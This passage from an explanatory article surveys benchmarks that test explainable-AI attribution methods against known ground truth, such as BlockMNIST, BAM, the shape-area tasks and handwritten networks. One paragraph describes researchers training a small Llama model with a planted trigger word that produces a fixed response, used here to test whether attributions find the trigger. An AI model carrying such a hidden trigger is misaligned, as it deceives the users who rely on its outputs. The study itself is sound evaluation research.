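The researchers then wrote a second answer key for the average-degree rule, marking the nodes with a degree above 3, which raise the average. They scored each explanation against both keys by the probability that a random node in the key has a higher relevance than a random node outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the 2024 results for BA2Motif. CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scores each node by its contribution to the weighted sum that produces the output.

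| Network | Integrated Gradients, motif key | Integrated Gradients, degree key | CAM, motif key | CAM, degree key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Judged only against the motif key, Integrated Gradients would seem to work perfectly on GIN and much less well on GESN. Its scores against the second key suggest that it explained both networks correctly and that they had learned different rules. On the fourth dataset, where the average degree doesn't separate the classes, both methods scored at least 0.94 against the original key for all three networks.

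The reasoning is partly circular, since the researchers inferred what the networks had learned from the explanations that such a benchmark is supposed to test. The inference is still convincing for GESN, because two different methods are unlikely to match the degree key perfectly by accident. It is weaker for GC, because Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the convolutional networks prefer the motif, but GC's explanations on this dataset fit the degree key better. Someone could settle the question by adding edges to a graph, without changing the motif, until the graph's average degree crosses the threshold, and checking whether the network's prediction changes.

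### BlockMNIST: a test of whether the method is at fault

In all these cases the method may have been right and the key wrong for the network. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli found a case that suggests the opposite in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Each BlockMNIST picture stacks two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels in random order. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block shows the same square with diagonal lines in every picture, so it contains no information about the class and a* is 1/2.

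The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, so they must have used the digit. But the gradient method highlighted both the digit and the null block. To test whether the networks also relied on the null block, Shah and colleagues set all its pixels to zero. The predictions stayed the same on almost every picture. This is strong evidence that the null block didn't decide the predictions, although the scores behind them may have shifted slightly.

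The researchers suspected that the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. The gradients of networks trained on this version clearly highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block, as the hypothesis predicts.

They also studied a simplified version. In its smallest form, the input consists of ten numbers, nine of which are zero. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and that number is the label. The last five are always zero. A model can solve the task by computing

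f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5

Suppose x_2 = 1, so f(x) = 1. The answer key contains only x_2, but the derivative of f with respect to each of the first five numbers is 1. The gradient method therefore rates all five as equally important and the last five as unimportant. Shah and colleagues proved that the same pattern can occur in an infinitely wide neural network with one hidden layer that separates the two classes by the largest possible margin. In theory, training tends towards this kind of solution.

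The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since changing x_1 from 0 to 1 would change f. It is wrong only when read as a list of the features that produced this output. In the same example, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives x_2 a score of 1 and every other input a score of 0, so not every gradient-based method makes this error.

The same explanation method can also pass on one network and fail on another, even when both are equally accurate and decide by the planted feature. Shah and colleagues trained other networks to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. These networks were just as accurate on BlockMNIST, but their gradients highlighted only the digit.

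### The blame problem

Shah and colleagues needed an extra experiment to attribute the error to the method. Without one, a mismatch between the explanation and the answer key could come from either the method or the network, just as it could when a heatmap for "dog" highlights the grass. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* and argued that it affects every answer key taken from artificial data.

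Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much an explanation's score can depend on the model. They took a network that detects signs of disease in chest X-rays and trained two further versions of it, rewarding one for Grad-CAM heatmaps inside masks drawn by radiologists and the other for heatmaps outside them. Both versions detected one condition, a widening of the central part of the chest, equally well, with an AUC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.87. For that condition, the hit rate, which measures how often the heatmap points to the masked region, was 0.93 for the first version, 0.00 for the second and 0.36 for the original network.

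So a hit rate of 0.36 alone is weak evidence about Grad-CAM. Because the extra training rewarded the heatmaps directly, it's also unclear whether it taught the networks to use different parts of the X-ray or only changed their heatmaps.

The pasted-shape pictures in *XAI-Units* raise the same difficulty even when the backgrounds are balanced. Lee and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which can combine information from any two patches of a picture at every layer. The three attribution methods they tested placed 68% to 71% of the relevance on the foreground for the transformers, compared with 94% to 96% for the convolutional networks. The researchers suggest that the transformers use more of the background. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the methods worked less well on transformers.

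A close match between an explanation and the planted features can also be misleading. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built MixMotif, a dataset in which they can make the rest of the graph, and not only the motif, predict the label. They trained one network on clean data and another on biased data. PGExplainer, a widely used method for explaining graph networks, produced similar explanations for both, and these still matched the motifs closely. Under the usual scoring, which treats the motif as the correct explanation, PGExplainer would score highly on the biased network while hiding the bias.

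Benchmark designers have tried to remove doubt about whether an accurate network uses the planted features by controlling the network more tightly. Three methods give progressively more knowledge of what the network does, but each makes it less like the networks people want to explain.

### Planting a mark the network cannot do without

The smallest fix is to change only the data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) weaken the link between the original picture and its label, then plant a new feature, such as a watermark, that predicts the label. A network can then reach high accuracy only by using the new feature.

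Suppose we discard the labels from a set of cat and dog photographs and toss a coin for each photograph. If the coin lands heads, we label the photograph 1 and put a small white square in its corner. If it lands tails, we label the photograph 0 and leave it unchanged. Only the square is related to the coin, so a rule that ignores the square is right half the time, and a* = 1/2.

It's possible to say more. Let u be the share of photographs for which adding or removing the square would change the network's answer. On the remaining 1 − u, the network gives the same answer with or without the square, while the label is still a coin toss, so it is right half the time. On the share u it can at best always be right. Its accuracy a therefore satisfies

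a ≤ u + (1 − u)/2 = (1 + u)/2, and so u ≥ 2a − 1

If the network is 99% accurate, the square determines its answer on at least 98% of the photographs. The accuracy must be measured on new photographs, because a large network could memorise the coin tosses for the training set.

A designer can also reassign only some of the labels, which keeps the task closer to the original. Suppose that 40% of the photographs get a coin-toss label and the rest keep their original label. Half of the coin tosses match the original label by chance, so a rule that recognises cats and dogs perfectly but ignores the square would be right on 60% + 20% = 80% of the photographs. A network with an accuracy of 95% must therefore use the square, while one with an accuracy of 75% might ignore it.

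The bound proves that the network uses the square, but the familiar problems with masks remain: the network may also use the rest of the photograph, one corner of the square may be enough, and there is no square to highlight when the coin lands tails. The proof also requires a less realistic setup, so a method that finds a bright square perfectly linked to the label may still miss the faint, overlapping evidence that ordinary networks use.

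In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to text. They insert artificial words that determine a sentence's label and check whether an explanation ranks those words highest. In the simplest case, one word determines the label. In a harder case, the label depends on the order of two inserted words, so the network has to use both.

Lee and colleagues planted a trigger word in a language model. They trained a small version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, to give one fixed response whenever the trigger appears in the prompt. One version of the model did this only moderately reliably. A second version was more reliable but worse at other tasks. The researchers then tested whether attributions for the response fell on the trigger, with these average scores (higher is better):

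| Method | Less reliable model | More reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

With the less reliable model, all five methods seem to fail. The second column shows that most of them can find the trigger when the model depends on it strongly, so the first column is weak evidence against those methods. Integrated Gradients scores low in both columns, which looks more like a weakness of the method. Lee and colleagues point to its straight-line path from the baseline to the input, which passes through points that correspond to no word.

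### Cutting the connections to other grid cells

Besides using a mark to show that a network uses something, researchers can cut connections to show that it can't use something else. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) changed the network to rule out influences between cells, like that of the second dog in the mosaic of two breeds. In the strictest version, the network processes each cell of the grid separately, and the score for a class depends only on the cell that shows it.

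If pixel p lies in another cell, changing it can't change the class score s, so ∂s/∂x_p = 0 whatever the network has learned. Any relevance assigned to p is therefore an error by the explanation method. This argument doesn't assume that the network is accurate or that it uses particular features to recognize a dog.

A small calculation shows how Grad-CAM can fail this test. It averages the gradient of the score over all positions in a layer, then multiplies the layer's activations by that average. Suppose that the layer has one channel and two positions, one per cell, with activations 2 and 3. The score comes only from the first position, so s = 2 and the gradients are 1 and 0. Their average is 1/2, and the heatmap is

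1/2 × (2, 3) = (1, 1.5)

Grad-CAM therefore places 60% of the relevance on a cell that can't affect the score. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients give that cell zero relevance, because they use the derivative at each position.

The result is certain for the altered network but harder to apply to ordinary ones. Many image classifiers average their last layer over all positions before computing the class scores, so the gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change it. The test is also very easy for gradient methods, since any method that multiplies by the derivative passes automatically, even if its heatmap inside the correct cell is pure noise.

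### Writing the classifier by hand

The strongest fix is to write the classifier by hand instead of training it, so that its rule is known completely and it can't have learned a shortcut. Guidotti took this approach in *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth* (2021). His image benchmark, seneca-img, comes with a classifier written to check whether a picture contains a particular pattern, and that pattern is the ground-truth explanation. If someone trains a new network on the same pictures, the pattern is no longer guaranteed to be the correct explanation, and a mismatch could again come from either the network or the explanation method.

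Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, wrote a convolutional network by choosing every weight themselves. Its first layer detects small patterns of 3 × 3 pixels. Later layers combine the detections with logical operations, each of which needs only a few weights. If a and b are 1 when a pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, then

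a AND b = clip(a + b − 1), a OR b = clip(a + b)

where clip replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. A class might require, for example, a certain pattern at one of two positions but not at both. The researchers traced the influence of each pixel back from the class score, including its sign. In their 2023 tests, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad both had a precision of about 0.7 for pixels that raised the score, meaning that about 70% of what they highlighted belonged there. For pixels that lowered it, the precision was only 0.44 and 0.47. Because Brandt and colleagues knew every weight, they could rule out a quirk of training as the cause.

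*XAI-Units* applies the idea to tables of numbers. Lee and colleagues wrote a small network for each of several kinds of behaviour, such as a weighted sum or a feature that cancels another. They borrowed this approach from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small function at a time. In one network, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the final probabilities. Six of the seven method variants correctly ignored these features. The seventh, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9. The network's rule was known, so the error had to come from the method or its code. The researchers traced it to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong set of outputs. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

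With a trained network, the same error might have been mistaken for a fact about the network. But results from handwritten networks don't always carry over to trained ones. When one feature cancelled another, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative, Integrated Gradients had an average error of 0.175 on the handwritten networks and 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that their handwritten network performs the cancellation in single neurons, whose gradients drop to zero, while training spreads it over many neurons. They acknowledge that performance on handwritten networks may not represent performance in practice.

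Akhavan Rahnama favours a compromise, which is to train a model simple enough to read. Logistic regression, for example, computes the logarithm of the odds of a class as a sum

w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_d x_d

and the term w_j x_j can serve as the correct score for feature j. The weights come from data, but anyone can inspect them. As he acknowledges, a method that explains such a model well may still fail on a deep network, which is what researchers developed these methods for.

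Writing the rule by hand doesn't settle how to divide the credit, and the same problem arose with min(x_1, x_2). When a handwritten network computes a OR b and both patterns are present, the key that Brandt and colleagues use gives each pattern one half. If importance were measured by how much the output drops when a pattern is removed, both would get zero, because either pattern is enough on its own.

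## A priori: importance fixed by the design of the task

When a network has to decide whether a disc is larger than a square, the task's designer can deduce where the relevance should fall and which sign it should have. Other a priori ground truths contain either less detail or more.

### Order, sign and size

Suppose that a picture has K parts and that g_j is the correct importance of part j. Designers deduce facts about g_1, …, g_K from the rule behind the labels, at one of three levels of detail:

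- **Order.** One part matters more than another, or the same part matters more to one network than to another.
- **Sign.** Each g_j is positive, negative or zero.
- **Size.** Each g_j is a number, such as 0.55 for circles and 0.27 for squares.

A more detailed ground truth requires stronger assumptions. A ranking of the parts by importance can still be correct if the network's rule differs somewhat from the designer's, but exact importance values can't. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two rules match, as with the graph networks that relied on the average degree. Even when they match, the designer must still derive each part's importance from the rule, and there is often more than one way to do that.

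### Order: objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, observed that nobody knows exactly how important a feature is to a trained network. But a designer can make a feature matter more to one network than to another. Their benchmark, BAM, does this with two networks and one set of pictures.

Yang and Kim cut objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and pasted them into photographs of scenes. They used ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset contains 100,000 pictures, 1,000 for each combination of object and scene. Each object is between a third and half the size of the scene and lies at a random position. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, so each picture contains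 only the one they pasted in.

In Yang and Kim's dataset, every picture has two labels, one for the object, such as "dog", and one for the scene, such as "bedroom". They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps to predict the other. Yang and Kim deduced that the object's pixels should matter more for the object network's prediction than for the scene network's.

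They then checked this deduction by removing the object or the scene and measuring accuracy. With ten classes, guessing gives 10%.

| | Original pictures | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

The order holds by a wide margin, but the evidence for it comes from altering the input to trained networks. BAM's ground truth is therefore deduced from the task's design and confirmed by an intervention.

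### BAM's metrics

Two of BAM's metrics use the average relevance in a region c, here the region that the object covers. For a network f and a picture x, scale the heatmap so that its values e_p lie between 0 and 1. Then

r_c(f, x) = (sum of e_p over the pixels in c) / (number of pixels in c)

The model contrast score compares the object network f_o with the scene network f_s on correctly classified pictures:

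MCS = (average of r_c(f_o, x)) − (average of r_c(f_s, x))

A heatmap of zeros gets a model contrast score of 0, but it would pass a simpler test that required low relevance on the object for the scene network.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. A pasted dog hides part of the scene that could have helped the network, so the region should have less relevance with the dog than without it:

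IDR = share of pictures for which r_c(f_s, x with object) < r_c(f_s, x without object)

Regions chosen at random score about 50%. Yang and Kim treat 1 − IDR as a false positive rate, where a false positive is an explanation that highlights something unimportant.

The two metrics differ in how well the design supports them. The design implies that the model contrast score should be positive, but not how large it should be. Suppose one method gives the object an average relevance of 0.9 for the object network and 0.1 for the scene network, while another gives it 0.6 and 0.4. Both correctly give the object more relevance for the object network, but the first method scores 0.8 and the second 0.2, and nothing in the task shows that 0.8 is closer to the truth.

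The input dependence rate uses only which version of a region should have more relevance, the one with the object or the one without it, but this order is less certain here. A dog might cover a patch of blank sky that the network never needed. Yang and Kim measured how often the scene network became more confident when they removed the object. They report 86.7% of correctly classified pictures in their text, but 79.5% for this network in their table. For the remaining pictures, the confidence stayed about the same, so the correct order is unclear. Even a perfect method might therefore score below 100%.

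### From two networks to ten

Yang and Kim also tried to produce a finer ranking of importance. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs appearing in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies the scene when dogs appear only in bamboo forests, but doesn't help when they appear in every class. The dog's importance should therefore fall steadily across the ten networks.

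Their accuracy measurements are good evidence for two levels of importance but not for ten. When dogs appeared in one to six scene classes, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no steady trend. When dogs appeared in seven or more classes, removing the dog changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

### What BAM found

In the 2019 tests, TCAV, which scores a whole concept such as "dog" instead of single pixels, had the highest model contrast score. Grad-CAM was a close second and SmoothGrad was third. Across the ten scene networks, the TCAV and Grad-CAM scores closely tracked the drop in accuracy. Guided Backprop's scores hardly changed, and its heatmaps showed the dog's outline even when the dog was useless for classifying the scene.

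Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the best input dependence rates, but the gradient had a low model contrast score. Yang and Kim concluded that users should choose a method based on which kind of error matters most to them.

A third test requires no special dataset. Yang and Kim computed a dog-shaped patch that leaves a network's outputs almost unchanged when added to a picture, and checked whether the relevance in that region changed by less than 10%. For most methods, it rose by more than 10% in over 80% of the pictures. Grad-CAM and the gradient were again the exceptions. The test may exaggerate the errors, because Yang and Kim kept only positive relevance. If some pixels in a patch raise the score and others lower it by the same amount, a faithful heatmap would still seem to highlight the patch.

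Grad-CAM's coarse maps are less of a disadvantage on BAM than on CLEVR-XAI because BAM's objects are large and its metrics average over the whole object. In their 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found no benchmark besides BAM whose ground truth gives only an order of importance.

### Sign: do circles or squares cover more area?

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) wanted to know which attribution methods geoscientists could trust. They trained a network to decide whether circles or squares cover more total area in a picture. Each picture has 65 × 65 pixels, with a value of 1 inside a shape and 0 elsewhere, and contains non-overlapping circles and squares of random number, size and position. The network trained on 450,000 pictures and correctly classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 test pictures.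 The training set was so large because the ground truth is fair only if the network learns the rule almost perfectly.

To derive the key, give each pixel i a contribution C_i of +1 if it lies in a square, −1 if it lies in a circle and 0 otherwise. The sum

Y = C_1 + C_2 + … + C_4225

is the area of the squares minus the area of the circles, and its sign determines the class. In one picture, two squares cover 270 pixels and a circle covers 180, so Y = 90 and the answer is "squares". For this answer, the key gives the squares' pixels a positive sign and the circle's pixels a negative one. Mamalakis and colleagues specify that the baseline is a blank picture.

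The argument for the key is that each feature in a sum contributes its own term. This is exact when each term depends on only one feature. Here, as Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge, a pixel's contribution also depends on its neighbours, since a single white pixel is neither a circle nor a square. The argument therefore works better for whole shapes than for pixels. Removing the circle raises Y by 180, but dividing that effect equally among 180 pixels is a convention, and a network might distinguish circles from squares mainly by their edges and corners.

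Mamalakis and colleagues measured the correlation between each heatmap and the key. In the individual pictures they reported in 2022, the results were roughly as follows:

| Method | Correlation with the key |
|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| LRP, composite rule with even spreading in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
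| LRP, positive-only rule | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values layer by layer. PatternAttribution first estimates which component of each neuron's input carries information. Over many pictures, the composite rule again had the highest correlation and the positive-only rule the lowest.

A sign key can reveal errors that a mask misses, as the low score of the positive-only rule shows. This version of layer-wise relevance propagation passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so every pixel gets the same sign as the class score. It highlighted both squares and the circle as evidence for "squares" and gave the background zero. Measured against a mask of all the shapes, that heatmap would have a perfect mass accuracy of 1. The composite rule does better because it uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers but keeps both signs in later layers.

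Another experiment tested how the heatmaps depend on the numbers that represent the picture. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the shapes became 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the change. All predictions stayed the same, but Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and most versions of LRP now gave the inside of the shapes no relevance, because these methods multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline of 0, and both are 0 there.

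Mamalakis and colleagues call this behaviour ignorance of zero inputs. For Integrated Gradients, much of the conflict arises because the method and the answer key used different baselines. The baseline in the answer key for the shifted pictures is an empty picture, in which every pixel is −1. Integrated Gradients was run with a baseline of zeros, which after the shift is a picture filled with the shapes' colour.

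The same issue affects an example the researchers give to support their criticism. For f(x) = cos(x_1) + … + cos(x_d) at x = 0, they say that each feature contributes cos(0) = 1 and that a score of zero would be misleading. But if the baseline is also 0, moving from the baseline to the input changes nothing, so zero is correct. For any sum of single-feature terms C_i(x_i), feature i's contribution relative to a baseline b is C_i(x_i) − C_i(b_i), which equals C_i(x_i) only if C_i(b_i) = 0.

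### Size: functions with known weights

An answer key with exact sizes requires a rule with numbers in it. In 2013, Cortez and Embrechts, in *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques*, tested ways of explaining models on five artificial regression tasks, where a model predicts a number, and five classification tasks. They fitted neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and decision trees to the data. One of their functions adds up three inputs between 0 and 1:

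ssin(x) = 1/2 sin(πx_1/2) + 1/4 sin(πx_2/2) + 1/6 sin(πx_3/2)

Each sine rises from 0 to 1, so the inputs can contribute at most 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6. Dividing these by their total, 11/12, gives intended importances of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, applied this idea to pictures. They replaced the three inputs with counts of circles, squares and crosses. Each picture has 128 × 128 pixels and contains at most two shapes of each kind. One version of the label uses the sine function and another the plain weighted sum

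0.55 n_1 + 0.27 n_2 + 0.18 n_3

where n_1, n_2 and n_3 are the counts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight of each kind of shape serves as its correct importance.

The third weight is not settled. It is 1/6 in the 2023 formula, but 0.125 in the accompanying explanation of 0.55 and in a 2026 benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. Using 0.125 would change the importances to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. A key that gives only the order of importance would be unaffected, but a key with exact sizes would be slightly wrong.

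The argument for the image key is that a network that estimates the function correctly must also have learned the function's weights. This is plausible for regression, because if adding a circle always raises the label by a fixed amount, an accurate network must raise its output by the same amount.

For classification, the argument fails. In the classification version, the label is 1 if

n_1 − 0.5 n_2 ≥ 0

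and 0 otherwise. With at most two shapes of each kind, the label is 0 only when the first kind is absent and the second is present. Once a picture contains a shape of the first kind, shapes of the second kind can't change the label, although their weight is half as large. Replacing 0.5 by any smaller positive number also leaves every label the same. A network can therefore classify every picture correctly without having learned the weight 0.5.

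Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested their key by comparing it with explanations from LIME, which they chose partly because it was widely used and tested. Since a picture has at most six shapes, they could run LIME on all 64 combinations of visible and hidden shapes instead of a random sample. The explanations nearly matched the key, both for the function itself and for a trained network, so the researchers concluded that the key was correct. But checking the key this way makes a benchmark for attribution methods depend on one of those methods. The match is also unsurprising for a weighted sum, because hiding a shape changes the output in proportion to its weight.

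### Comparing a heatmap with exact sizes

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) used keys of this kind to compare 13 methods in a second paper that year, *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*. They measured agreement in two ways. Let e be the heatmap and g the key, each scaled so that its values add up to 1.

The similarity metric, SIM, adds up the overlap at each pixel:

SIM = sum over all pixels p of min(e_p, g_p)

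It is 1 if the two maps are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. (The 2023 comparison calls it MIN.)

Earth mover's distance, EMD, treats relevance as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one map into the other:

EMD = smallest possible sum of f_pq × d_pq

where f_pq is the amount moved from pixel p to pixel q and d_pq is the distance between them. A value of 0 means that the maps are identical. The full formula adds a penalty if the maps have different totals.

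Suppose that a picture is a row of ten pixels and that the key puts all its relevance on pixel 1. With distances divided by the longest one, 9, three heatmaps score as follows:

| Heatmap | SIM (higher is better) | EMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on pixel 2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Everything on pixel 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on pixel 1, half on pixel 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SIM can't distinguish a near miss from a complete one, whereas EMD can. Both measures require non-negative values, so neither can check signs.

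For the comparison, the researchers placed the shapes on textured backgrounds. Every picture in one dataset has the same black and white stripes, and every picture in another has the same wood texture. The backgrounds in the third come from 5,640 textures. For each dataset, the researchers trained a network that made nearly perfect predictions. The table shows the 2023 averages for ten of the 13 methods on the first and third datasets.

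| Method | Stripes: EMD | Stripes: SIM | Many textures: EMD | Many textures: SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.143 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
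| KernelSHAP | 0.442 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.394 | 0.015 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.302 | 0.039 |

Five methods that work backwards through the network scored far better than the rest by EMD on both datasets, and they also led on the wood texture. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that these methods are the most faithful and that researchers should drop those with low fidelity. The methods that hide parts of the picture did badly, which the researchers attribute to out-of-distribution inputs. When every training picture has the same stripes, a picture with some stripes missing is unlike anything the network has seen. When the training pictures have many backgrounds, the network learns to ignore them, and RISE improved from 0.913 to 0.302.

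There is reason to be cautious about the ranking, because the researchers used default settings for every method, and on CLEVR-XAI the choice of settings changed the scores considerably. LIME had nearly matched the earlier key when it hid exact shapes, but now ranked between eleventh and thirteenth on every measure. Its segments no longer had to coincide with the shapes, so these ranks reflect its settings as much as the method itself.

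RISE's score of 0.913 is also hard to interpret as a distance. If both maps add up to 1, even a uniform heatmap has an EMD of at most about 0.54 in a square picture. A score this high would require nearly all the relevance to lie in the corner opposite the shapes, so the penalty for different totals may have raised it.

The SIM scores are low for every method. The best is 0.245, which means that the heatmap and the ground truth overlap by only about a quarter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise in the heatmaps, but the ground truth may also lower them, because it covers whole shapes even if the network needs only a corner.

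Shape size causes another difficulty. If every pixel is assigned the weight of its shape, a circle of 100 pixels gets a total importance of 100 × 0.55 = 55, while a cross of 400 pixels gets 400 × 0.18 = 72. The cross then has the higher total, although a circle adds more to the label and a shape's size doesn't affect the label.

### A known function does not fix importance

These difficulties would remain if a network had learned the designer's function perfectly. Take the weighted sum

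f(x) = 0.5 x_1 + 0.25 x_2 + 0.125 x_3

at the input x = (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). There are at least three reasonable ways to score the features:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Weight × value | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.0625 |
| Weight × (value − 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each feature's weight is the derivative, so it measures how much a small change in that feature would alter the output. Weight times value compares the input with a baseline of zero. The last row compares it with a baseline of 0.5, which is each feature's average if its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

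The three measures give importances of different sizes. By weight, the order is x_1, x_2, x_3. By weight times value, x_1 drops from first to last. Relative to the average, the order by magnitude is again x_1, x_2, x_3, but x_1's importance is negative because its value is unusually low, and x_3's is zero because its value is exactly average.

The designer has to decide what "important" means before calling any row the ground truth. Everyone agrees on the function, so more training data or a better network wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The attribution methods don't cause it either, because for a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values return the same scores once they use the same baseline.

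Nonlinear functions add another complication. If the earlier sine function for pictures counts one shape as 0.5 and two as 1, the first circle provides 71% of the circles' maximum contribution, since sin(π/4) is about 0.71, and the second provides only 29%. In a picture with two circles and one square, removing a circle lowers the output by 0.55 × 0.29 = 0.16, while removing the square lowers it by 0.27 × 0.71 = 0.19. By this measure, a single square matters more here than a single circle, although circles have about twice the weight.

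One response is to treat the weights as global importances, which describe the whole function rather than any particular input. But each input's share of the importance still depends on the measure. *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis* (Cortez and Embrechts, 2011) uses a function that adds two sine terms with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and puts the impact of x_1 at around 70%. Cortez and Embrechts measured importance by varying the inputs and recording how the output changed. If both inputs vary over the same interval, the range of the output gives x_1 a share of 70%. The variance depends on the squared weights, so it gives x_1 a share of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Cortez and Embrechts observed the same tendency in their models.

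Global weights are also a poor ground truth for local explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues raised this objection in 2026 against both the original functions and their adaptation to images. Their new benchmark for tabular data instead derives importance from interventions on the trained model.

### The border with identity

The 2026 review classifies BAM and BlockMNIST inconsistently. Both benchmarks fit either description, because their images can be used with either kind of ground truth.

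BAM has a mask for every object, so an identity test could measure how much of the object network's relevance falls inside the mask. Yang and Kim instead compared the relevance of the same region across networks or pictures, which requires knowing only in which case the region should matter more. BlockMNIST has a mask too, covering the block with the digit, but its designer also knows in advance that the digit should matter more than the uninformative block, which is an a priori claim.

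The definitions differ in what counts as an error. Suppose a heatmap puts 70% of its relevance on a target object and 30% on the rest of the picture. The 30% is wrong under the identity definition, but the heatmap is correct if the key specifies only that the object matters more.

When Yang and Kim replaced the scene with grey in BAM, the object network's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1%. The scene must therefore have affected some of its answers, and a faithful heatmap for those pictures would give the scene some relevance. An identity key would penalise that heatmap, but the order between the two networks remains correct.

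The identity definition can also be seen as a special case of a key with sizes, in which one part has a weight of 1 and every other part has a weight of 0, forming a mask. The designer has then deduced that everything outside the target object has an importance of exactly zero. This is hard to justify, because a network can have a good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label.

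## Statistical association with the label as the test of importance

The strictest definition drawn from the design of a task counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues in Berlin proposed it because a reader who sees a high score for an unrelated feature may wrongly conclude that the feature is connected with the label.

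### A useful feature that is unrelated to the label

Let z and d be independent random numbers with mean zero, where z is a signal and d a disturbance. The label is z, and the model receives two features:

x_1 = z + d, x_2 = d

The best model is f(x) = x_1 − x_2, because the disturbance cancels and leaves exactly z. But x_2 is independent of the label, since z and d are independent. A feature like x_2 is called a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

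Suppose that z and d are normally distributed with variance 1. A model that sees only x_2 can't do better than always guessing zero, which gives a mean squared error of 1. With only x_1, the best guess is x_1/2 and the error is 0.5. With both features the error is 0. The second feature is informative only when the first is known. For example, if x_1 = 4, the label is 1 when x_2 = 3 and −1 when x_2 = 5.

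When z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are x_1 = 4 and x_2 = 3, and the output is 1. Setting x_2 to zero changes the output to 4. Removal therefore gives x_2 an importance of 1 − 4 = −3, while the association definition gives it none.

Medical data can have the same structure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker for it whose normal level differs by sex. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex diagnoses the disease more accurately. In photographs, parts of the background that show the lighting conditions could help a network correct the object's brightness.

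### A necessary condition

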